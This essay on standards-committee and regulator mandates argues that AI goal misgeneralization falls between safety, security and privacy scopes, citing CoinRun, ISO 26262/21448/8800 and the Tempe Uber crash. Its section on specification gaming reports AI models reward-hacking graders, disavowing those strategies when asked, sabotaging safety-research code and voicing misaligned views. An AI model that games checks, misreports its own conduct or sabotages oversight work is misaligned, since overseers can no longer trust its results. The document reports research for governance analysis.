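# How dividing AI risks among existing specialist committees leaves some failures without an owner

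## How risks are assigned to committees, and the AI failures in question

Most of the rules that keep technical products safe come from standards committees and regulators. Engineers on standards committees, many of them employed by industry, write the technical detail. Regulators use powers granted by a legislature to decide what a company must do before and after it sells a product. Both divide their work by subject. When artificial intelligence came into use in cars, medical devices, phone networks and offices, they mostly assigned its risks to their existing groups for safety, security or privacy.

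Those groups tend to define their work by the cause of a harm, such as a broken part, an attack or a company's misuse of personal data. An AI system can do harm without any of these causes, for example when it runs as its developers built it but pursues the wrong goal. Such a failure may have no owner, meaning that no body has both the mandate to deal with it and a working requirement, test or reporting duty that applies to it. A mandate is what a committee or agency may deal with under its scope statement, terms of reference or founding statute.

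### How a committee gets its subject

The Croatian standards body HZN publishes the usual definition of a standard: a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. According to the *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), world trade law treats standards as voluntary and "technical regulations" as mandatory. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a law can rely on a standard and a large customer can refuse to buy anything that doesn't meet it.

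The most important organisations here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies. The current edition of their shared rulebook, the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), describes how committees are created. A national body, an existing committee or one of several other parties files a proposal with a draft scope, and the national bodies have twelve weeks to reply. If two-thirds of those voting are in favour, and at least five of the supporters promise to take an active part, the technical management board can either create the committee or give the work to an existing one. Using an existing committee avoids the need for a new secretariat and chair, which is probably one reason new risks are so often assigned this way.

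A new committee has twelve months to agree on its title and scope, which the management board must then approve. The scope must be short and begin with "Standardization of" or "Standardization in the field of". ISO/IEC give three reasons for having a scope. It helps people with a question find the right committee, keeps two committees from doing the same work, and helps stop a committee from going beyond what the board authorised. None of these reasons is to ensure that every serious hazard falls within some committee's scope.

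ISO and IEC look for gaps through the management board, which is responsible for reviewing the need for work in new fields. The board can set up a Standardization Evaluation Group, a temporary body that normally lasts 18 to 24 months and whose tasks include a gap analysis of existing work. The group can make recommendations but may not write standards.

Committees in related fields must also set up a liaison, a formal channel for exchanging documents and views. In its guide for newcomers, ISO presents liaisons as a way to share information and expertise and to give a broad range of stakeholders a hearing. The rights that come with one are modest. A liaison representative may attend the other committee's meetings and send in comments, but may not vote, and may comment only on matters within the competence of their own committee. On a strict reading, if a failure lies outside both scopes, neither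 side's representative has standing to raise it. The stronger instrument is a joint working group, in which committees share a project and agree which of them has administrative responsibility for it. (ISO and IEC also have rules for settling overlaps, which come up with the international AI committee.)

A regulator's mandate comes from a statute, which may let the regulator demand evidence, refuse a product, order a recall or impose a fine. A standards committee can do none of these things. A regulator's mandate is also harder to change. A committee that finds its scope too narrow can draft new wording and ask the management board to approve it, but a regulator has to argue that the statute already covers the problem, and perhaps lose in court, or wait for the legislature to change the law. However, regulators' mandates are often defined by product or industry instead of by cause, so a regulator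 can be responsible for a kind of accident that no committee has ever studied.

### Three questions about cause

The broadest definition of safety covers harm from any cause. *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"; Zhao, 2026) surveys the terms and recounts that Guide 51, ISO and IEC's general guide to safety, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines how likely a harm is and how bad. But few engineers work from Guide 51 day to day. They use standards for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical, electronic or software systems. The general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Carmakers found this too narrow and added safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle function that is badly specified or performs too poorly, though nothing has broken.

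Cybersecurity is the protection of systems and data against deliberate attack or unauthorised access. Specialists usually divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Zhao borrows a distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety covers harm the system may do to its surroundings and security covers harm the surroundings may do to the system. Privacy, as committees and data-protection authorities handle it, is the protection of people against improper collection, use or disclosure of information about them.

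After an accident, a safety investigator asks whether something malfunctioned, a security investigator asks whether someone attacked the system, and a privacy investigator asks whether someone mishandled personal data.

There are good reasons for separating safety from security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the division through older industries. In aviation, safety means sound aircraft and correct procedures, while security means screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors, and different people are good at each. In nuclear power, treaty negotiators handled the two separately. Safety engineers estimate how often accidental faults occur, largely from records of earlier ones, and try to make them rare. Security specialists assume an opponent who will find the weakest point, so they plan for the worst case. Neither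 method suits an AI system with a misdirected goal. The system can have a perfect record in familiar conditions, so past data put the frequency of failure near zero, and there is no opponent to anticipate.

Many AI researchers would object that their definition of safety already covers such failures, and they are right about the definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, with security dealing with deliberate attacks and safety with unintended harm, and it lists misaligned objectives under safety. Qi and colleagues also place reward hacking under safety. They describe a US National Science Foundation research programme that included "safe generalization in unseen domains", and therefore wrongly generalised goals, but excluded work on securing systems against adversaries.

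So a committee's scope depends heavily on whether it uses "safety" in the sense of Guide 51 or of IEC 61508, and its name does little to show which. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Zhao reads the new name as signalling a shift towards national security and criminal misuse. One would have to look at what the institute tests to know whether it dropped anything.

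### Goal misgeneralization: the agent that ran past the coin

In goal misgeneralization, a trained system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training signal was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, to train an agent to play a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end but generally ignored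 the coin.

The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same points in training, so the agent could not learn from them which goal its designers intended.

Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. For an observed path *τ*, they compare p_agt(*τ*), the probability of the path if something with a goal produced it, with p_dev(*τ*), its probability if a mechanism without a goal did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt(*τ*) > p_dev(*τ*). The measure worked well in a small grid world, where it gave an agent with the wrong goal a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, against 0.0674 for one without a goal. The researchers concede that the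 calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so no committee could adopt this definition as a test in a standard.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so raw scores are misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better. A modified agent reached 65.42%.

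Varying the coin's position during training is a known remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent did far better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the pattern with an agent that had trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and could later find them anywhere. But somebody has to think of moving the coin, and the agent gives little warning. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved its performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, it asked only after making mistakes. Further probing suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so a monitor checking it for signs of doubt would have had nothing to detect.

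Those results are older and come from toy agents, and two studies from 2026 extend them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different target in each, and then offered them 276 pairings of objects. Each agent had fairly orderly preferences, and a single score per object predicted about 90% of the agent's choices. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even where the second stage gave no reward for those preferences. An assessor who examines only the last stage of a system's training could therefore miss where its goal came from.

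In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built the equivalent of the coin game for language models. The reward was correct, so this is goal misgeneralization rather than the reward hacking named in the title. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. Then they shuffled the options. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.82 to 0.31, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and picked A anyway. In one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, this happened in about two-thirds of answers.

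Larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy. Further training on questions with shuffled answers helped unevenly, and two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on general-knowledge questions, a subject their training had not covered. A certifier who used only questions like those in the original training set, where the answer was always A, would have passed every collapsed model.

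### Specification gaming and emergent misalignment

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by the system's score on the reward as written, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralization. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that meets its goal of a mess-free room by switching off its own vision.

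Real cases of reward hacking are now common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a set of them in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It ran OpenAI's o3 model on automatically scored programming and research tasks, and found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on one collection of tasks, RE-Bench, and in 8 of 1,087 on a larger collection, HCAST. The likeliest explanation for the gap is that in RE-Bench the model could see how the scoring worked. When asked to write a fast version of a calculation, for instance, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that. When METR asked the model about such strategies, its answers disavowed them. A standard that only sets a score to reach is unlikely to manage this problem, because a model can get a passing score by reward hacking.

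Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after developers train a model on a narrow, seemingly unrelated task. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave none. In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a security class, and the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the intent behind the examples.

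Other groups soon reproduced the result with different training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and got up to 40% misaligned answers (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They saw the effect even in models with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then connected emergent misalignment to reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests and trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on unrelated measures, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating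 was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misalignment, though the model still cheated.

A security team might claim emergent misalignment, and it would be right if an outsider had slipped bad examples into the training data, since that outsider is an attacker. But if the company's own staff chose the data in good faith, there is no attacker. Mishra and colleagues make a related point about their experiment, in which behaviour shifted on unrelated questions although every training example was true.

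### An agent that passes all three questions

In a hypothetical case, a gas company trains an agent to dispatch its repair crews and rewards it for each real leak that a crew fixes. The reward is sound, but nearly all the leaks in the training data are in the old iron pipes of the city centre. The agent learns to group visits sensibly and keep crews out of traffic. Then the company replaces the iron pipes, and the remaining leaks are in a suburb where a contractor has fitted a bad batch of joints. The agent still plans efficient routes, but it keeps sending crews to the centre. Reports from the suburb go unanswered, and a house there explodes.

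The functional-safety engineer finds that the servers ran, the sensors read correctly and the software carried out what the trained model computed. The joints were faulty, but the agent's purpose was to find faulty joints. The security team finds no intrusion or data tampering. The privacy officer finds that the company collected and used customers' addresses and crew rosters lawfully. All three have investigated properly and found no failure in their own areas, but the agent is still sending crews to the wrong part of town.

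The example depends on the first question being narrow. If a SOTIF standard for gas dispatch existed, an engineer using it would ask whether the function performs well enough when nothing has broken, and would have a fair chance of catching this failure. A gas safety regulator would certainly act after the explosion, since its mandate covers the harm whatever its cause. But it may have no rule that required the company to look for a misdirected agent beforehand. The delay matters because, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later steps in a long run of actions before anyone detects it.

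### Four ways to end up without an owner

Committees and agencies can leave a failure like this one ownerless in four ways, and a different kind of evidence would count against each.

| Finding | What the documents look like | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded in writing | A scope, standard or statute puts the failure, or a class that contains it, outside | Another body has taken it on, with a requirement in force |
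| Not mentioned | No wording reaches the failure, by name or in general terms | The body already applies its general wording to this failure |
| Divided with no lead body | Several bodies hold a part each, and none answers for the whole | A joint group or a law names one that does |
| Assigned without a requirement or test | A body has the mandate but has issued nothing that a product could fail | A test, limit or reporting duty that applies now |

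The ISO/IEC rules allow for all four. A committee that excludes a topic from its scope must name the other committee responsible for it, if there is one. Otherwise, the exclusion can stand without naming another committee.

When the scope of a committee for a type of product mentions no particular aspect, such as test methods or technical requirements, the committee covers the whole subject. The absence of the words "wrong goal" from such a scope therefore doesn't show that the failure is outside it. "Not mentioned" is a fair finding only where the general wording doesn't cover the failure either.

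Under a note to the same rule, a committee that covers a subject does not have to write anything about it, but any document on the subject, if one is needed, will come from "that committee and no other". A failure can therefore be assigned to a committee that publishes nothing on it for years, while other committees have a reason not to write about it.

Evidence that a body is responsible for a failure varies in strength. The strongest is a record that an authority refused a product, ordered a recall or demanded a fix, and gave that failure as its reason. The next strongest is a clause in force that a product could fail to meet. The weakest is a word like "safety" or "trustworthiness" in a scope, since an auditor cannot measure anything with it. The date of the evidence also matters, because a body can gain or lose a duty between two editions of a document.

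Such a clause can be roughly outlined for goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses two fractions to describe the dangerous situation. α is the share of training situations in which the intended goal and a proxy for it lead to different behaviour, and β is the share of such situations after deployment. Trouble is most likely when α is close to zero and β is close to one. A committee could require developers to list the plausible proxies for their system's goal, estimate α for each, and test the system in situations where the goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. The gas company would then have had to simulate one month with the leaks outside the city centre.

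## Road vehicles: hazards that arise when nothing is broken

Carmakers have the kind of standard the gas company lacked. ISO published it in June 2022, more than ten years after the industry's first functional-safety standard and four years after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though no part of the car had failed.

### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

The first edition of ISO 26262, published in November 2011, applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. It covered only hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. It did not cover their "nominal performance", meaning how well they work when nothing is broken, even for systems such as brakes and adaptive cruise control that may have their own performance standards.

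ISO 26262 defines a malfunction as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that functional safety therefore covers an error only if it makes the system depart from what its designers intended. Another standard would have to cover whether the intended behaviour is itself safe, and in 2011 there was none.

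The procedure for analysing hazards has the same limit. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, then score each malfunction in various driving situations on three scales: exposure, or how often the situation arises (E0 to E4); severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3); and controllability, or how hard it is for an average driver to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). If none of the scores is zero, they add them up. A total of 10 gives the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level, ASIL D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Brakes that fail on a busy motorway might score E4, S3 and C3, for a total of 10. A hazard that involves no malfunction doesn't get onto the list, so nobody scores it.

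This mattered little for the systems the committee had in mind. Schildbach considers the safety of the intended behaviour a trivial or minor concern for airbags and stability control, where everyone knows what the system should do and a human driver deals with everything else on the road. An automated car has to deal with everything else too. Schildbach also warned that engineers would struggle to check safety goals for machine-learning driving algorithms.

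### A close vote on a separate standard

The engineers responsible for ISO 26262, who form working group 8 (WG 8) of the ISO subcommittee for vehicle electronics, noticed the gap themselves. Schnellbach and Griessnig (2019) write in *Development of the ISO 21448* that the group decided "years ago" to close it, but give no date. A working draft existed by February 2017.

The trade press gives a more specific account. According to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, the group first meant the new material to be Part 14 of the second edition of ISO 26262, but the material was so large and complex that it delayed that edition, and the group eventually submitted it as a separate document.

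A committee member supports part of this. Kurt Shuler, a marketing executive at the chip-design company Arteris, helped to develop the second edition. McLellan (2018), in *History of ISO 26262*, a blog post based on a conversation with Shuler, reports that one part of what might have been in ISO 26262 had gone into another standard. Shuler told Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, that the decision to develop a separate standard was a "close vote" and that sceptics had questioned the need for one. In Fogarty (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Are Reshaping The Tech World*, Shuler adds that it almost failed to pass because of its "philosophical element". So the split is well supported, and so is the disagreement over it. The number 14 rests on Automotive IQ alone. (The second edition has only twelve parts, so there would have been a thirteenth to account for as well.)

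ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) came out on 10 January 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448, a Publicly Available Specification, which is provisional and needs less agreement than a full standard. Its scope was also narrower than its title suggests. In April 2018, Tech Design Forum's *ISO 26262* (2018) described the draft as guidance for automation levels 0 to 2, at which a human driver must still watch the road. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced the specification in June 2022 and covers automation up to level 5, at which a car can drive itself anywhere.

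Carmakers therefore had no ISO document on hazards that arise without a fault for a little over seven years after the first edition of ISO 26262. For cars that drive themselves, the gap lasted about ten years and seven months. I think the split caused little of this delay. If Automotive IQ is right, the new material was holding up the second edition, and the provisional version came out soon after that edition did. Most of the delay came before the vote or during the three and a half years it took to turn the provisional document into a full standard.

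### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, while the provisional document was still a draft, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

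| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary after each change, otherwise travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
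| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The hold ends; a warning sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. They found that Uber's developers had designed the system without any provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The design also discarded the record of where she had been each time the system changed its classification, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

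Other choices limited the braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so when the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision with a deceleration of at most 7 m/s², increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact speed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before.

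The investigators' figures give a rough idea of how much the classification errors mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, about 50 metres from the pedestrian, and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own limits on braking. It could have stopped in time if the system had correctly predicted her path at that moment and braked at once. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 metres to stop.

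NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a mobile phone, not the design. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

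Still, the design left the operator as the only real safeguard. Uber also told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). That improvement did not require repairing any part. The claim is a company's account of its own product, but it is hard to see why Uber would exaggerate how avoidable the death had been.

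The Tempe crash involved a badly specified function, and there is no sign that the system had learned a wrong goal. An engineer applying ISO 26262 would have found that the hold on braking worked as designed. The later SOTIF documents describe this kind of hazard well, but it isn't clear that they would have applied, because ISO 21448 covers systems installed in series-production vehicles and Uber's was an experimental system in a modified vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is responsible for regulating vehicle safety in the US, had issued guidance on automated vehicles, but NTSB found that the guidance offered no means of evaluating a driving system.

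### What ISO 21448 covers and what it leaves to others

SOTIF depends on the term "functional insufficiency", which ISO (2022) divides into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One of ISO's examples is a cruise control whose following distance is incompletely specified, so the car gets too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability, such as a sensor range that is too short.

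In either case, something in the surroundings has to set off the hazard, and ISO calls this a triggering condition. In another of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the motorway. Whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition, and the system's poor recognition is the insufficiency. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road mid-block, and the lack of provision for such people was an insufficiency of specification.

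Engineers have to find these combinations before customers encounter them. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known hazardous scenarios and for estimating the risk from unknown ones, and the 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles after sale. This differs from ISO 26262, which, as ISO explains, assumes that the intended functionality is safe.

ISO also maps the causes of hazardous events to standards. Faults in electronics go to ISO 26262. Functional insufficiencies go to ISO 21448, as do the insufficiencies of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms", which are listed separately. Attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities go to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. An engineer who finds that a car misreads a sign therefore has to identify the cause before choosing a standard.

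Two other exclusions are not so clearly covered elsewhere. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, including a driver who falls asleep while supposed to be supervising the car. But it excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and ISO's map of causes has no entry for it. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool the hands-on check probably counts as feature abuse, although carmakers can foresee this about as easily as they can foresee a driver falling asleep.

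The standard is also not intended for existing functions with well-established design and testing methods, such as airbags and stability control. This exclusion makes sense while carmakers build those functions in the established way, but it makes less sense if they replace the control software with a trained model.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, partly solves that second problem. It covers AI in any safety-related electronic system of a production vehicle, apart from mopeds. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to that unit, but ISO 21448 doesn't, because it is for functions that need awareness of the car's situation.

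A different group wrote it. Fraunhofer IKS's *Interview with Moritz Schneider* says that working group (WG) 14 of the same subcommittee handles safe AI, while WG 8 remains responsible for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Schneider, a functional-safety expert at BMW, chairs WG 8 and also takes part in WG 14. His work in both groups is likely to help coordination more than a formal liaison would.

The document extends both older standards. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system. For functional insufficiencies, it builds on ISO 21448 and adds a model of their causes, which developers use to derive safety requirements for the AI system. Its long clause on data includes a safety analysis of the dataset. One clause covers how to derive requirements for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The table of contents lists no counterpart for reinforcement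 learning, the method used to train the CoinRun agent.

ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for the process or the product, because uses of AI in vehicles vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Developers instead build an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI in a particular vehicle system is safe enough. An assessor can reject a poor argument, but there is no common limit that every product must meet.

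The document does not cover hazard analysis or risk analysis, which ISO leaves to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083. The last of these, on the safety of automated driving systems, was still a draft in December 2024. The AI team therefore starts with requirements based on hazards that someone else has listed. In most cases this is a reasonable division of labour, because harm to people comes from the behaviour of the whole car.

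ISO/PAS 8800 covers the engine control unit but leaves its hazard analysis to other standards, and ISO 21448 doesn't apply to it. The remaining standard is ISO 26262, whose analysis starts from malfunctions. Suppose the trained unit has learned to save fuel by holding back power just as a driver pulls out to overtake. An experienced team would probably have listed "too little power" as a malfunction regardless of the cause, since the designers didn't intend it. A team that looks only for faults could miss it while following a defensible reading of all three documents.

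ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the general framework of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions. It takes its AI definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, the international AI committee's vocabulary, "unless in conflict with safety-specific definitions". This rule makes sense because car engineers need a single meaning for a word like "risk". But it also means that the definitions cannot include a broader idea of safety from AI research if it conflicts with the existing ones.

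The subcommittee is already replacing the document, which ISO marked for revision on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publication. Two proposals for follow-on specifications failed. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, covered general requirements and ended on 16 March. On 7 October 2026 the subcommittee registered a new project for a full International Standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will contain the definitions and concepts for a series.

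The scope of the 2024 document covers undesired behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. The new series replaces that list with "AI errors". The subcommittee has yet to agree on a definition of that term, which will determine whether it includes a car skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

### A car that follows the car ahead

A hypothetical driving policy shows how these standards together apply to a wrong goal. A company trains the policy on recordings of careful human drivers, and the policy learns to steer and brake as they would. The specification requires the car to stop at red lights. At nearly every junction in the recordings, the car ahead stopped at red and moved off at green, so a policy that copied the car ahead did as well as one that obeyed the light. The policy learns to obey the light when its car is first in line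 and to copy the car ahead otherwise.

This policy passes the obvious test of stopping the car at an empty junction. But when another driver speeds through just after the light turns red, the car follows at a safe distance, steering smoothly, and enters the junction as the cross traffic starts to move.

The engineer applying ISO 26262 finds that the cameras, computers and brakes worked and that the software ran the trained model correctly. Running a red light is unintended behaviour, so it meets the literal definition of a malfunction. But the standard's measures are meant to prevent and control faults, and the engineer has no fault to remove. ISO grants that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but says that the measures against them are specific to ISO 21448. The security engineer applying ISO/SAE 21434 finds no attacker.

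There is good support for the view that the term "functional insufficiency" was written for exactly this problem. ISO lists unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm among the possible causes of hazards that arise without a fault, and says that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard also has clauses on planning algorithms, and its map of causes explicitly places AI insufficiencies within its scope.

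This failure fits the two halves of the definition less closely, but I think the better reading is that ISO 21448 covers it as an insufficiency of specification. The company did specify that the car must stop at red. However, ISO counts derived requirements as part of the specification, and the company had no derived requirement that the training data include drivers who run red lights. The policy can see the light and is able to stop, so its problem is goal misgeneralization rather than a performance insufficiency, which is a limitation of technical capability.

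It is harder to find out that a driving policy has learned to follow the car ahead even through a red light. "The car enters a junction against a red light" should be on any competent list of hazards, whatever the cause, and an engineer who works through the conditions that could trigger it may well think of a driver ahead who runs the light. One simulated test would then expose the policy. If nobody thinks of that case, the company has to rely on driving far enough to encounter it. Suppose that the car ahead runs a red light at random, on average once in every 20,000 km of driving. In a 10,000 km road test, the test car then has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of meeting no such driver, and the policy would finish with a clean record.

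Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers would most naturally catch the problem when analysing the dataset. An analyst could check how often the car ahead and the light disagree in the recordings, a share (α) that is close to zero here. But an analyst who only checks that the data include enough junctions, weather conditions and times of day would approve the dataset. Neither the definitions in ISO 21448 nor the contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a step where developers list the other goals that their training would have rewarded equally well.

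Such a step would also affect the repair. A company that discovers the failure through one triggering condition will probably add recordings of drivers who run red lights to the training data and test that scenario again. The policy might then learn to obey the light, or it might learn to respond to the cross traffic instead, which would also fit the new data. Engineers can measure whether the replacement for a short-range sensor has a longer range, but when a policy has learned the wrong goal, passing the old test is weak evidence of what it has learned instead.

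So a wrong goal in a self-driving car has an owner on paper, but that owner has no test aimed at it. Whether the failure is found depends on which scenarios someone chooses to test.

### Whether to redefine safety

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think the existing terms are too narrow for readings like the one above. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they argue that the standards define safety mainly as reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have identified, and rely on assumptions made when vehicles had human drivers.

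The evidence is a list of incidents, most involving robotaxis. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the count later rose to 74. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle a situation safely. Stopping lowers the risk of a crash, but it can also block a fire engine. In another incident, a robotaxi following a long articulated bus tracked only the front half and drove into the back half. Another robotaxi braked hard but still struck a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. After stopping, it lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the person underneath.

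Koopman and Widen identify four jobs that human drivers used to do and that the definitions now have to cover. The system must cope with objects and events that no one listed in advance, and recognise when it has left the conditions it was built for. It must avoid causing trouble for others on the road, such as fire crews. It must also obey legal and ethical limits, even where breaking them might lower the total risk. To illustrate this last job, they imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, which many people would call unacceptable.

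They propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints. One constraint would typically be to keep risk reasonable, and others could come from traffic law or from the people the vehicles affect. A "loss" would include injuries, property damage and burdens on the public. "Risk" would include patterns of losses, so many small harms to the same neighbourhood could count for more than their sum.

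This would make the car-following policy easier to judge. Drivers are legally required to stop at a red light, so the policy would violate a constraint the first time it followed another car through one, even if no one was near. Nobody would need to decide whether the cause was a limited capability or an incomplete specification, or to estimate how often a collision would result.

Koopman and Widen cite a recall, under NHTSA's authority, of a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The system did what its designers intended, but NHTSA can act against any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and it treated the behaviour as one. A recall is the strongest kind of evidence that a failure has an owner, but NHTSA stepped in only after the software was on the road.

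One argument against redefinition is that ISO 21448 already covers much of what Koopman and Widen describe, including the articulated bus, because these are functional insufficiencies by any reasonable reading. A carmaker could also object that the new terms have no clear limit. One of Koopman and Widen's examples of a safety problem is that robotaxis may draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer. That may be true, but a braking engineer can do nothing about it, and an assessor has no way to test for it. Under the narrow definitions, two engineers in different companies can score the same malfunction and reach the same ASIL, but they seem unlikely to agree on the "importance to stakeholders" of a pattern of losses.

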